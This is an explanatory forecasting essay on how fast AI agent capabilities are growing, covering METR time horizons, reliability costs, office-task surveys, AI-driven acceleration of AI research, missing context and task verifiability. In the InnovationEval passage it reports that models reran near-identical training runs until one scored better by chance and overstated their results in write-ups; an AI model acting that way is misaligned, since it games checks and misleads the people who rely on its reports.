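The interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the lower end, Opus 4.6 was barely better than its predecessor, and at the upper end the horizon had doubled almost four times. METR has too few long tasks to narrow the interval. It enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more, up from 14 (METR, 2026).

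In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

The same proportional increase in task length can take more improvement at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. A tenfold increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took much less improvement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models passed 30 minutes long ago, so a forecaster who extrapolates from their earlier progress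 may expect too much. However, horizons kept doubling at least as fast after that point, which suggests that the underlying ability was growing faster than before.

METR prefers an exponential curve, with a constant doubling time, because it fitted the data for 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve for the trend over time. The data show no slowdown yet, so tiny differences in the early points would greatly change the estimated ceiling. This is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from the data, but a ceiling may still exist.

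Small differences in the doubling time make a large difference to the forecast over four years. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, doubling every seven months gives about 1,100 hours by the end of 2029, or more than six months of full-time work. Doubling every four months gives about 35,000 hours, or about 17 years of full-time work.

Even a horizon of 1,100 hours wouldn't show that AI could do six months of an accountant's work. METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly come from software, and a computer can score them. METR found similar growth in other fields, but from very different starting levels. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and they also scored substantially lower when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

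### What a higher success rate costs

Half of the attempts fail at the 50% horizon, which no employer would accept. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has proposed a simple model for working out the horizon at a higher success rate. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. The chance of getting through a task of length *t* is then

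*P*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*H*),

where *H* is the 50% horizon. A task twice as long as *H* has a 25% chance of success, and one half as long has about a 71% chance. To find the length at which the agent succeeds with probability *p*, solve for *t*:

*t* = *H* × ln *p* / ln 0.5.

For 80% success, ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 is about 0.32. The table uses the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6.

| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Opus 4.6 | Doublings needed to get back to 12 hours |
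|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 12 hours | 0 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 3.9 hours | 1.6 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 1.8 hours | 2.7 |
| 99% | 0.015 | 10 minutes | 6.1 |

If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every seven months, agents that succeed at 12-hour tasks half the time would need another three and a half years to succeed 99% of the time, or two years if it doubles every four months.

The real penalty for requiring higher reliability may be larger. For GPT-5, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR measured about 25. This is probably because GPT-5's chance of a fatal mistake varied a lot between tasks. Its results suggest this, since it always completed some tasks and always failed others. It would then fail even some short tasks, which lowers the 80% horizon. This hurts an employer who assigns tasks at random, but one who knows which tasks the agent always completes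 could get high reliability on much longer work by assigning only those.

METR publishes no 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. METR expects the trend at high success rates to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which have been very similar to each other. If so, requiring a higher success rate delays the forecast date without lengthening the doubling time.

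### Rising tides and crashing waves

The survey by Mertens and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, a research group, measures progress on ordinary office work. They wrote two examples of each task and had five models, from a pool of more than 40, attempt each example. The people who rated the results also estimated how long the work would take a person. The March 2026 version of the paper uses more than 17,000 ratings, mostly of tasks that take between 20 minutes and 10 hours.

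Doubling a task's length lowers the odds of success by about 9% in this survey, compared with about 43% for GPT-5 in METR's tests. Mertens and colleagues found that success clearly declined with length in only about a quarter of the job families. One possible explanation, which they set out mathematically, is that length matters when each step depends on the one before. A ten-hour market report may consist of ten sections that hardly affect each other, while a mistake at any point in ten hours of debugging can make later steps fail.

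The ratings may understate the effect of task length. The survey used estimated task times, whereas METR timed people at work for most of its tasks, and random errors in estimated times make a slope look flatter than it is. But the Center for AI Safety had times from freelancers who had done the work, and it still found that AI performance on the RLI did not decline with task length. It decided against calculating time horizons for the test. Outside software, a forecaster therefore has little basis for converting METR's hours into a share of office work.

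A flat slope also makes time horizons misleading, because when success barely depends on task length, a small improvement moves the 50% point a long way. In the survey, the best models went from 50% success on tasks of three to four hours in mid-2024 to 50% on week-long tasks in the third quarter of 2025. Over the whole period the horizon doubled every 3.8 months, but the success rate on tasks of any given length rose by only 8 to 11 percentage points a year. The success rate is therefore the number to extend, and Mertens and colleagues project a rate of 80–95% for usable work by 2029.

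Workers would get much less warning under one pattern than under the other. Suppose AI now does a quarter of a claims handler's reports well enough to send. For that share to reach three quarters, the odds of success have to rise ninefold. If the odds rise about 42% a year, as in the survey, this takes a little over six years. If progress on the reports followed the pattern of METR's software tasks, with GPT-5's slope and a time horizon that doubles every seven months, it would take a little over two. Mertens and colleagues call the faster pattern a crashing wave, in which AI goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding before people have time to prepare.

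In the survey, AI reaches any given success rate on tasks ten times as long only about 11 months later. With METR's steeper slope, the gap is about two years. A worker who moves from short tasks to long ones to stay ahead of AI would therefore gain less time under a rising tide. If firms hand work over only once AI succeeds 90% of the time, a slow rise in ability could still change many jobs at about the same time.

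### AI that speeds up AI research

These projections all assume a constant pace, but AI companies increasingly use AI to build better AI. Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research and development by August 2026. From August to October, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much this speeds up progress. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them.

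The doubling comes largely from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on it were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

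Cotra, who didn't work on the assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when AI could replace a company's human researchers. Their model of AI progress, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gave February 2027. Extrapolating the growth in staff estimates of how much AI boosts their work gave mid-2028. The methods rely on much of the same evidence, so their rough agreement is weaker support for the dates than it seems.

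Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI can make a research discovery by itself. In their test, InnovationEval, they gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a better way of training a model. They compared the results with a technique that human researchers had published too recently for either model to have seen. Fable 5 achieved none of the human technique's gain. Sol achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, but 15% with equal running time, because its method slowed training down.

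Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and they overstated their results in their write-ups. Newer models that had probably seen the human technique in their training data still didn't match it, so the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. This evidence comes from a single discovery, and Owen and Bye say that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

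The two findings are compatible. METR's estimate concerns progress on well-specified tasks at a company full of human researchers, who can choose the ideas and check the results while AI writes the code and runs the experiments. Such a team could double its speed even if AI produced no good ideas. But for the acceleration to continue without those researchers, AI would have to get much better at the work InnovationEval tests.

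For the model question, a forecaster should not count the acceleration twice. METR compares progress since October 2025 with progress before it, and the RLI scores all fall in the later, faster period, so the RLI curve already includes any acceleration. Making the curve steeper would require evidence that progress has sped up again.

The MIT survey's data end just before the faster period begins, so a correction makes sense here. The best models succeeded at 70% of one-hour tasks in the third quarter of 2025, and at the old pace they would reach 90% around mid-2029. They would reach it in the first half of 2028 at 1.4 times that pace, and in the second half of 2027 at 1.9 times. The figure for all developers seems the safer choice, since Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models. Even that figure may be too high for office work, because faster gains on a general index need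 not bring equally fast gains in producing reports a manager would accept.

### What could slow progress down

METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration at Anthropic, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes this finding as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep speeding up. Automated researchers still need computing power for their experiments, and a shortage could slow them. Research at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed without hitting that limit, which rules out the most pessimistic views, but Davidson thinks the most plausible version of the argument always predicted a later shortage. Some discoveries may also come only from training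 larger models, which extra researchers can't substitute for.

Some of the recent rapid progress came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Companies can't keep shifting spending towards it indefinitely. If a company raises reinforcement learning's share of its training compute from 1% to 50%, the share grows fiftyfold, but it can then only double. After that, growth depends on buying more computing power or using it better. Investors will fund more computing power only as long as they expect a return.

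Data may be the tighter limit for office work. Practice costs little when a computer can check the answer, as with code. Judging a floor plan or an advertisement takes an expert, and Scale AI uses three evaluators for each RLI result because automatic marking isn't good enough. If training on such work also needs expert judgement, practice will remain expensive and AI will improve more slowly there than in software.

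Only a severe slowdown would keep the best RLI score below 50% until the end of 2029. The odds of success would have to grow at less than a sixth of their recent pace, or less than a third if half of the recent rise came from the setup. If the score is instead assumed to rise by a steady number of points, that pace would have to fall by half. A forecaster could reasonably give about an 85% chance that the score passes 50% by then. Most of the remaining 15% would cover a stall in computing power or funding, a deliberate pause, or the possibility that the recent rise owed more to the setup than it seems.

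## Adjusting for the context the AI is given

The tests behind these projections mostly include everything the AI needs, but an employee's tasks seldom do. Suppose a client emails the account manager for a quote on 40 infusion pumps. The manager may know that last year's price list is still in the shared folder beside this year's, and that only the finance department can open the payment records. The manager may also know that the firm promised this client a discount in March, and that the sales director badly wants the order because it would be the first in the region. The email includes none of this, and a boss who forwards it won't add it because the manager already knows.

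How much to take off a test score depends on where the missing information is.

| Where the information is | How the AI can get it | How this fails |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt and its attachments | Somebody writes a long, complete prompt | The AI overlooks a detail or follows one that no longer applies |
| Somewhere the agent may look | Search tools and connected accounts | The agent lacks permission, opens the wrong version of a file, or doesn't realise it should look |
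| Only in people's heads | The agent asks, or somebody writes it down | The agent guesses instead of asking, or nobody has time to answer |
| Nowhere yet, because people learn it over months on the job | Notes that the AI keeps from earlier work, or further training | The notes leave out the reasons, and training needs many examples |

### Shorter instructions

Patwardhan and colleagues tested how well GPT-5 does GDPval tasks when the prompts give less context. They rewrote the prompts without details such as where to find particular data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. The new prompts were on average 42% as long. Experts again compared GPT-5's work with the human professionals' work, and GPT-5 did worse than it had with the full prompts. It had trouble working out the missing context.

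The experiment combines missing information that an agent can find if it looks hard enough, such as data in an attached file, with information it can only guess, such as an unwritten formatting preference. A forecaster also can't subtract the points GPT-5 lost from a current score, because GPT-5 is more than a year old and the experiment used an early version of the tasks.

Real instructions may not be much vaguer than GDPval's. Patwardhan and colleagues report that experts rated 89% of the full prompts as about as clear and detailed as they would expect at work, and 8% as too vague. But an employee who receives a similar prompt also knows the firm. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge, the firm's own software or communication with other people. The discount for context therefore mainly adjusts for the kinds of work that GDPval excludes.

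### Information that comes out in conversation

People often remember relevant details only when they see a draft. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how well AI models perform when a user supplies the details bit by bit. They split complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message.

In one of their problems, a boy needs 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before it is given the melting rate will calculate that he needs three hours. The right answer is five, because he gains only 12 an hour.

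Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions came in pieces over several messages than when they were complete from the start. Rewording the instructions explained little of the drop, since models that received all the pieces in one list kept 95% of their original performance. The models' best runs got only about 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs on the same task more than doubled. The models tended to answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions and then stick to their first answer.

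Real users might not reveal facts so slowly, but in a smaller experiment the problem appeared even when the instructions were split across just two messages. The scoring was also generous, because a model could answer after every message and Laban and colleagues counted its best attempt.

Repeating the information helps. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 91% when it got all the details in one list, 59% when they came one at a time, and 77% when they came one at a time and the user restated them all at the end. Restating them closed a little over half of the gap. A firm can get closer to 91% by having the AI summarise the requirements and starting a new conversation from the summary.

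Newer models have the same weakness. Laban's team tested models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10–20% on Python programming.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise in September with eight models, some of them small. Average accuracy fell from 92% to 55%. On code, accuracy fell only from 96% to 93% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 97% to 88% for Claude Sonnet 5. On database queries, both models fell from 94% to about 42%.

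The database result looks suspicious because five of the eight models, which differ greatly in size and ability, got either 45 or 46 of the 107 tasks right. Such close agreement suggests that something in the dialogues prevents almost any model from solving the rest. A forecaster should give more weight to the code results, where the best models have nearly closed the gap.

Chen and colleagues also had the user suggest a change and then reject it. In one example, a user who is buying four bags for $300 asks about buying two instead, then decides to stay with four. The answer is still $300, but a model may reply $150. Accuracy was 8 points lower on average than in the same dialogues without the suggestion. Based on their figures, Claude Sonnet 5 lost about 3 points and GPT-5.6 Luna about 9. This matters for any firm that plans to give an agent its whole email archive, which will contain many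 discounts that were proposed and then refused.

Changes the user wants can also lower performance. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) reports losses of up to about 30% when users revise their requests during the conversation. On software tasks, several agents, including GPT-5.1, used all 100 tool calls they were allowed.

Training may fix much of this. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five small models to wait or ask for a missing detail before answering. They then trained each model to give the same answer after a long conversation as it would give to the complete instructions in one message. On mathematics problems, the models reached 92–100% of their single-message performance. The models could already solve the problems but hadn't learned to handle instructions that arrive in pieces. It would be surprising if the big AI companies couldn't teach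 their models to do this by 2029, although checking an answer in school arithmetic is much easier than checking whether work meets a client's wishes.

### Information that the agent has to find

Agents already do well in tidy simulated offices. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) tested 24 models on 690 workplace tasks, and nine completed more than 80%. It also counts harmful side effects, such as an email to the wrong person. An employer has to weigh these effects before connecting an agent to real accounts, because the access that lets it find a client's payment history may also let it write to the client.

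Scores are lower when the material is messier or closer to real work. The highest score in February on APEX-Agents, which includes irrelevant folders, was 30%. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *EnterpriseClawBench*, a set of 852 tasks, from records of real workplace sessions with AI agents. On the 120 tasks they checked by hand, the best combination, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, scored 0.663 out of 1. The researchers had recovered the necessary files and rewritten the prompts, so the agent didn't have to work out which files mattered in a whole company's records. We can't tell how much of the gap in scores comes from clutter, because the tests differ in too many other ways.

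A common way to supply documents is retrieval, in which software searches a collection and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that retrieval improved answers to questions that need several facts. But models still did worse when the question came in pieces, with every search method tested. Including the user's earlier messages in the search helped with six of the seven methods.

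When an agent's conversation gets too long, the software usually replaces the older parts with a summary. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested whether personal agents could still use earlier evidence as a conversation grew and after such a summary. GPT-5 was right at every stage in 76 of 100 cases. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, got worse and increasingly confused where evidence had come from. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups, although the AI judge didn't see all the earlier evidence and may have marked some good answers as wrong.

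Better access to information won't fix every failure. For example, GPT-6 Astra could have noticed, even without inside knowledge of Epoch AI, that its pilot experiment had given the models too little room to answer.

### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel (2025) thinks the hardest information to give an AI is what people learn by doing the work. He had spent more than 100 hours building AI tools for his podcast, for tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at these short, text-only tasks. A human editor might also start at 5 but would improve by noticing what the audience liked, while the model would still make the same mistakes in its sixth month.

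He compares correcting a model to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. A student tries once and makes a mistake, and the teacher sends the student away and writes instructions for the next one, who has never played. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the instructions become.

Models learn within a session. When Patel rewrote a bad paragraph and showed the result to the model, its next suggestions were better, but the improvement disappeared when the session ended. Summaries of a session save only part of what the model learned. Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement Patel had worked hard on with it, because the summary had left out the reason for the change. He concluded that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave a 50% chance that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish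 by 2028, and the same chance that it could learn a job as easily as a person by 2032.

The replies attack different steps of this argument:

- One author of *AI 2027* agreed about the problem but gave a 50% chance of a solution by the end of 2028, because AI would by then be speeding up AI research.
- Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thought that people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which reinforcement learning could imitate. AI is worse at judging its own work and needs more examples, but both weaknesses are shrinking. He also thought that ordinary extra training would probably fix Patel's podcast tasks, and that something other than learning limits AI in most useful work.
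- Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, points out that once he has worked out how to make AI do a task, the problem stays solved.
- Miessler, in *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, blames Patel's limited experience with the tools.

Mowshowitz's point is strong for repeated work. If a firm spends 40 hours writing down how it prepares quotes, and the AI then prepares 2,000 of them, that comes to just over a minute per quote. The point is weaker when each client is different or the standard keeps changing, because somebody has to keep rewriting the notes. Patel's editors have also learned many things that neither they nor he could put into words.

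In December 2025 Patel predicted that AI companies would release early versions of such learning within a year, but that reaching human level might take another five to ten years. Meanwhile, companies were teaching AIs particular skills in advance, such as building financial models in Excel. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* contrasts this with people, who don't need to rehearse every program they might use.

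Products have since made it easier to give an agent a firm's information. The Oxford e-Research Centre (2026) describes ChatGPT Work, Claude Tag and Kimi Work as places where agents handle research and documents and take on work from a team. An agent with stored notes and access to old files can look up facts such as what a client paid last year, which make up much of what a new employee learns in the first few weeks. There is much less evidence that six months of corrections improve an agent's judgement. The training methods that helped with conversations can't replace this learning, because researchers apply them before the model is used for the client's work. Patel now gives an earlier date for expert-level AI, but he still regards learning on the job as a limit today.

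If someone solves the problem, this part of the discount could disappear quickly, because copies of one model could pool what they learn in thousands of firms, which no human employee can do.

### The new-hire checklist

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quotes, suggests thinking of an agent as an employee or intern you would hire. A forecaster can turn this idea into a procedure:

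1. Collect recent examples of the task, and list everything a competent new hire would need to do each one well, including answers from colleagues.
2. Mark which items the agent can reach with the permissions it will really have.
3. Group the tasks by the item that is hardest to supply.
4. Use the test score for tasks that arrive complete, and a lower success rate for each of the other groups.
5. Average the rates, weighted by each group's share of the work.

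Suppose the medical-equipment firm reviews its last 100 quotes. It takes GDPval's last reported record, 74%, as its starting estimate of the chance that the AI's quote is at least as good as the account manager's. The shares below are invented, and some of the rates are guesses, marked as such.

| Hardest item to supply | Share of quotes | Success rate | Reason for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the request and attachments | 50% | 74% | GDPval score |
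| Payment history or old quotes, in connected accounts | 25% | 65% | Guess |
| The sales director's plans, which the agent must ask about | 15% | 50% | A third lower, as in Laban's newer tests |
| A sense of what this client will accept | 10% | 25% | Guess |
| All quotes | 100% | about 63% | Weighted average |

If the firm connects no accounts and nobody answers questions, the second and third groups might also fall to 25%, and the average would be just under 50%. If the director writes a page of notes that covers the regional plans and half the client knowledge, the average rises to about 69%. Going from 50% to 69% would take more than two years at the pace of progress Mertens and colleagues measured in office tasks. A forecast therefore has to specify how much preparation the firm does.

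The firm could replace the guesses with results by running the agent on past quotes with and without the extra information. Twenty quotes would probably be too few. If the agent passed 15 with the information and 12 without it, the difference could easily be luck. If the information made no difference and only three results changed, all three would change in the same direction a quarter of the time.

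The discount also depends on the test. APEX-Agents already makes the agent search through clutter, and Epoch's tests include the context a new employee would have, so applying the full discount to their scores would count the same problem twice. Remote Labor Index scores need little correction when used to forecast freelance work, because people doing that work also start with little context.

The model question needs only a small discount because the agent gets the same files, accounts and background information as the person, a randomly chosen professional who has probably never worked for the firm. Neither knows the sales director's plans or the client's habits. If this hurts both equally, only the difficulty of searching the accounts counts against the AI, and the 74% in the example falls to about 72%. The full discount applies to the stronger claim that AI will do better than the account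 manager who has served the same client for five years.

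## Adjusting for the type of task

AI can do much better at one task than another even when it has equally good context for both. Suppose the account manager has to prepare a quote for 40 infusion pumps and write the opening page of next year's sales brochure. The firm can check the quote against the price list in a few minutes. It won't know whether the page works until clients have seen it, and even then two sales directors might disagree.

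Six features of a task help to predict how well AI will do.

| Feature | Favours AI | Counts against AI |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | A computer or a clerk can test the result quickly | Only an expert can judge the result, or nobody can for months |
| Goal | "Work out the price of 40 pumps" | "Find out why sales fell in the north" |
| Output | Text, code and spreadsheets | 3D models, music and video |
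| Taste and judgement | The worker follows a rule | The worker decides what to leave out |
| Other people | Nobody else is involved | The worker has to persuade or calm somebody |
| Cost of an error | Somebody can easily correct it | A client acts on it |

### Why checking matters so much

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a 2025 essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei, starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. But fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and finding out whether a new diet is good for people would take years.

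Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The ideal task meets five conditions:

- everyone agrees on what a good answer is
- checking an answer takes seconds
- many checks can run at the same time
- the result of the check closely matches the quality of the answer
- the check can rank answers from worse to better

The reason is that in reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes the choices behind the high-scoring attempts more likely. The more scores a company can collect, the more the model can learn. An expert needs an hour or more to make one GDPval comparison, while a computer running a two-second test can score 1,800 programs in an hour.

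A check also helps after training, because an agent can keep trying until its work passes. Google's AlphaEvolve takes this approach to problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that will hold 11 smaller ones. It proposes solutions, measures them and builds on the best.

Retrying helps more when the check is more accurate. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of success on each attempt. With a perfect check, ten attempts give it an 89% chance of at least one success. If the check passes all good work but also 30% of bad work, only about 45% of what it passes will be good, however many attempts the agent makes. If it passes 1% of bad work, about 96% will be good.

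People can make a task easier to check by preparing in advance. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and test cases for a program. The account manager could do the same with a spreadsheet that recalculates every quote.

Kruer (2026), in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, doubts that this will work for most jobs. Writing an exact specification takes someone who knows both the field and how to write specifications, and few people do. It can also cost more than doing the work. In processor design, Kruer says, a typical project has about three times as many engineers specifying and testing the design as creating it. If the same ratio held for an office task, the firm would have to use a specification three times to break even, even if the AI were free. It would recover the cost on quotes, which it sends by the hundred, but not on a market analysis it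 needs only once.

Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, expects machine checking to spread from proofs and code to all other knowledge work. A document would come with a list of properties that AI models had confirmed, such as accurate facts, consistent logic, a new central idea and readable prose. Checking facts and logic seems within reach. Judging whether an idea is new or prose is readable depends more on taste, and AI judges have a poor record there. The AI judge that the Center for AI Safety built for the Remote Labor Index (RLI) accepted two to three times as many projects from new models as it should have.

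### Mathematics and code compared with open-ended work

AI's greatest successes of 2026 fit Wei's law. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and Claude writes nearly all of Anthropic's code. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) points out that the new mathematical results an OpenAI system produced in August came with proofs other people could check. Kruer considers pure mathematics the best possible case for AI agents because the theorem is already an exact specification, mathematicians have examined it for decades, and the proof-checking program is very hard to fool.

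AI agents have done much worse at research without a fixed target. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would any conference submission.

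The agent did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had proposed directions much like the researchers' own, then dismissed them after trying them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. In both runs it gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes when Kirgis and colleagues gave it one of the questions.

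Retrying helps only if an agent can work out what to do differently. The agent sent its drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. It responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Publication at a top conference is a much higher standard than most paid work has to meet.

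Ordinary office work shows a similar pattern, though. Hong and colleagues tested models on Epoch AI's own work and found that they did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that require judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. When they gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphic style and asked it to design a graphic, the model crammed in too much information, while Epoch's designer produced a clean, simple chart.

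### Whether the gap is growing

Kapoor and colleagues call the difference between checkable and open-ended tasks a "growing chasm". An agent can improve a known score by trial and error, but according to Kirgis and colleagues, a group that includes Kapoor and both coauthors of the "chasm" article, it can't choose hypotheses or decide what evidence would settle a question that way. If companies train AI mainly on tasks that are easy to check, it should also keep improving faster on those tasks.

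Their experiment is a single round of tests, so it is evidence of a gap but can't show whether the gap is growing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's models could handle grew far more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends implied. But Naam compares real work with extrapolations, which may be too high.

Defenders of faster timelines can reply that results on open-ended work are improving too. METR asked models to design new tests of AI and had its staff rate the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the designs were "clearly below the bar" a year ago and that those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". However, METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, so the bar must be fairly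 low.

Other tests support this. The best RLI score rose sixfold in eight months, and human judges did the scoring throughout. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra about 90 points above its predecessor on a test of long office assignments. The scale works like chess ratings, so that gap corresponds to winning about 63% of direct comparisons.

Both sides can be right, because the answer depends on how they measure the gap. Suppose AI's success rate rises from 80% to 95% on checkable tasks and from 10% to 30% on open-ended ones. The gap shrinks from 70 to 65 percentage points, but it grows from 36 to 44 if measured as the odds of success on checkable tasks divided by the odds on open-ended ones.

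The model question depends on whether AI's open-ended work becomes better than a typical professional's by the end of 2029. That can happen even if the gap between AI's performance in mathematics and in open-ended work widens, so the size of the gap matters little.

### Format, people and costly errors

In the first GDPval results, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 did worse when the deliverable was plain text than when it was an Excel file, even though AI models learn mostly from text. Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 14% on plain text, 45% on Excel files and 48% on slides, and GPT-5 scored 22% on plain text and 36% on Excel files, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025).

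The Decoder suspects that the judges favored neat layout, which plain text lacks. Another possible explanation is that the plain-text tasks included more messages that depend on tone. These models are more than a year old, so a forecaster shouldn't use the figures for current ones, but they are still a reason to check whether a high score came from content or appearance. One can improve while the other gets worse. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra's analysis was better than its predecessor's but its presentation was worse.

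The RLI is the best source for visual and audio work, but the Center for AI Safety reported only an overall success rate for each model, not rates by category. Separate rates would be very uncertain anyway. If a category had 20 projects and an agent succeeded at three, the agent's true success rate in that category could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 36%.

Two of the Center's examples illustrate the differences. One client wanted a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's version was much better than earlier models', but the prongs holding the stone looked unprofessional. In an animated advertisement for a tree-care company, newer models produced smoother movement and matched the voiceover better. Neither of Fable 5's results was good enough for a client to accept.

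However, "visual" is too broad a category, because the same models that finish some digital art quickly can't yet playtest a real-time game. Agents also have trouble with professional software, so a forecaster should ask whether a visual task requires such software.

Even among easily checked subjects, a model may be better at one than another. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) scores models separately in the two fields. Most Claude models did better on software tests than their general scores predicted and worse on mathematics tests, although the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores. Each company's training priorities are a likely cause. The separate scores can't be used to tell which field is improving faster, because Epoch scales both to its general index. A mathematics score of 160 means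 that a model does as well on mathematics tests as expected for a model with a general score of 160, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*.

For work with other people, there are more theories than measurements of AI's ability. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that AI is weak at social reasoning and emotional intelligence because these depend on brain functions that are hard to infer from behaviour. For example, a negotiation transcript records what the seller offered, but not that the seller sensed the buyer was bluffing. Mineault and colleagues find that current benchmarks largely ignore such abilities, so forecasters have little data to extrapolate from.

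Three economists argue in a new book that a messy job will protect its holder from AI better than a difficult one (Owens, 2026, *Take the messy job*). In *AI, Messy Jobs, and the Future of Schooling*, Petrilli (2026) reviews the case for mentally demanding work that involves dealing with people. These predictions are about employment rather than what AI can do. A mediator might keep the job because clients want a human, even if an AI would write a better settlement proposal.

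The more an error costs, the higher the success rate the AI needs, even if the task is no harder. Suppose a firm saves $20 each time an AI does a task correctly. If a mistake costs $50, the firm comes out ahead once the AI succeeds more than 71% of the time. If a mistake costs $1,000, the AI has to succeed more than 98% of the time.

### How the weights change the answer

A forecast about "most digital work" needs the AI's success rate on each type of task and the share of working hours spent on that type. In the table below, success means the AI's work is at least as good as a typical professional's. The shares of hours are illustrative and describe two imaginary economies with the same AI.

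| Type of task | Present success | Basis | Hours, mostly documents | Hours, mostly decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and spreadsheets from supplied material | 74% | GDPval, February 2026 | 35% | 20% |
| Code and data analysis | 80% | Guess | 15% | 5% |
| Routine steps in business software | 69% | GPT-6 Astra on a workflow test that Artificial Analysis runs | 20% | 15% |
| Video, music and 3D design | 16% | RLI, July 2026 | 5% | 5% |
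| Open-ended research and planning | 25% | Guess | 10% | 25% |
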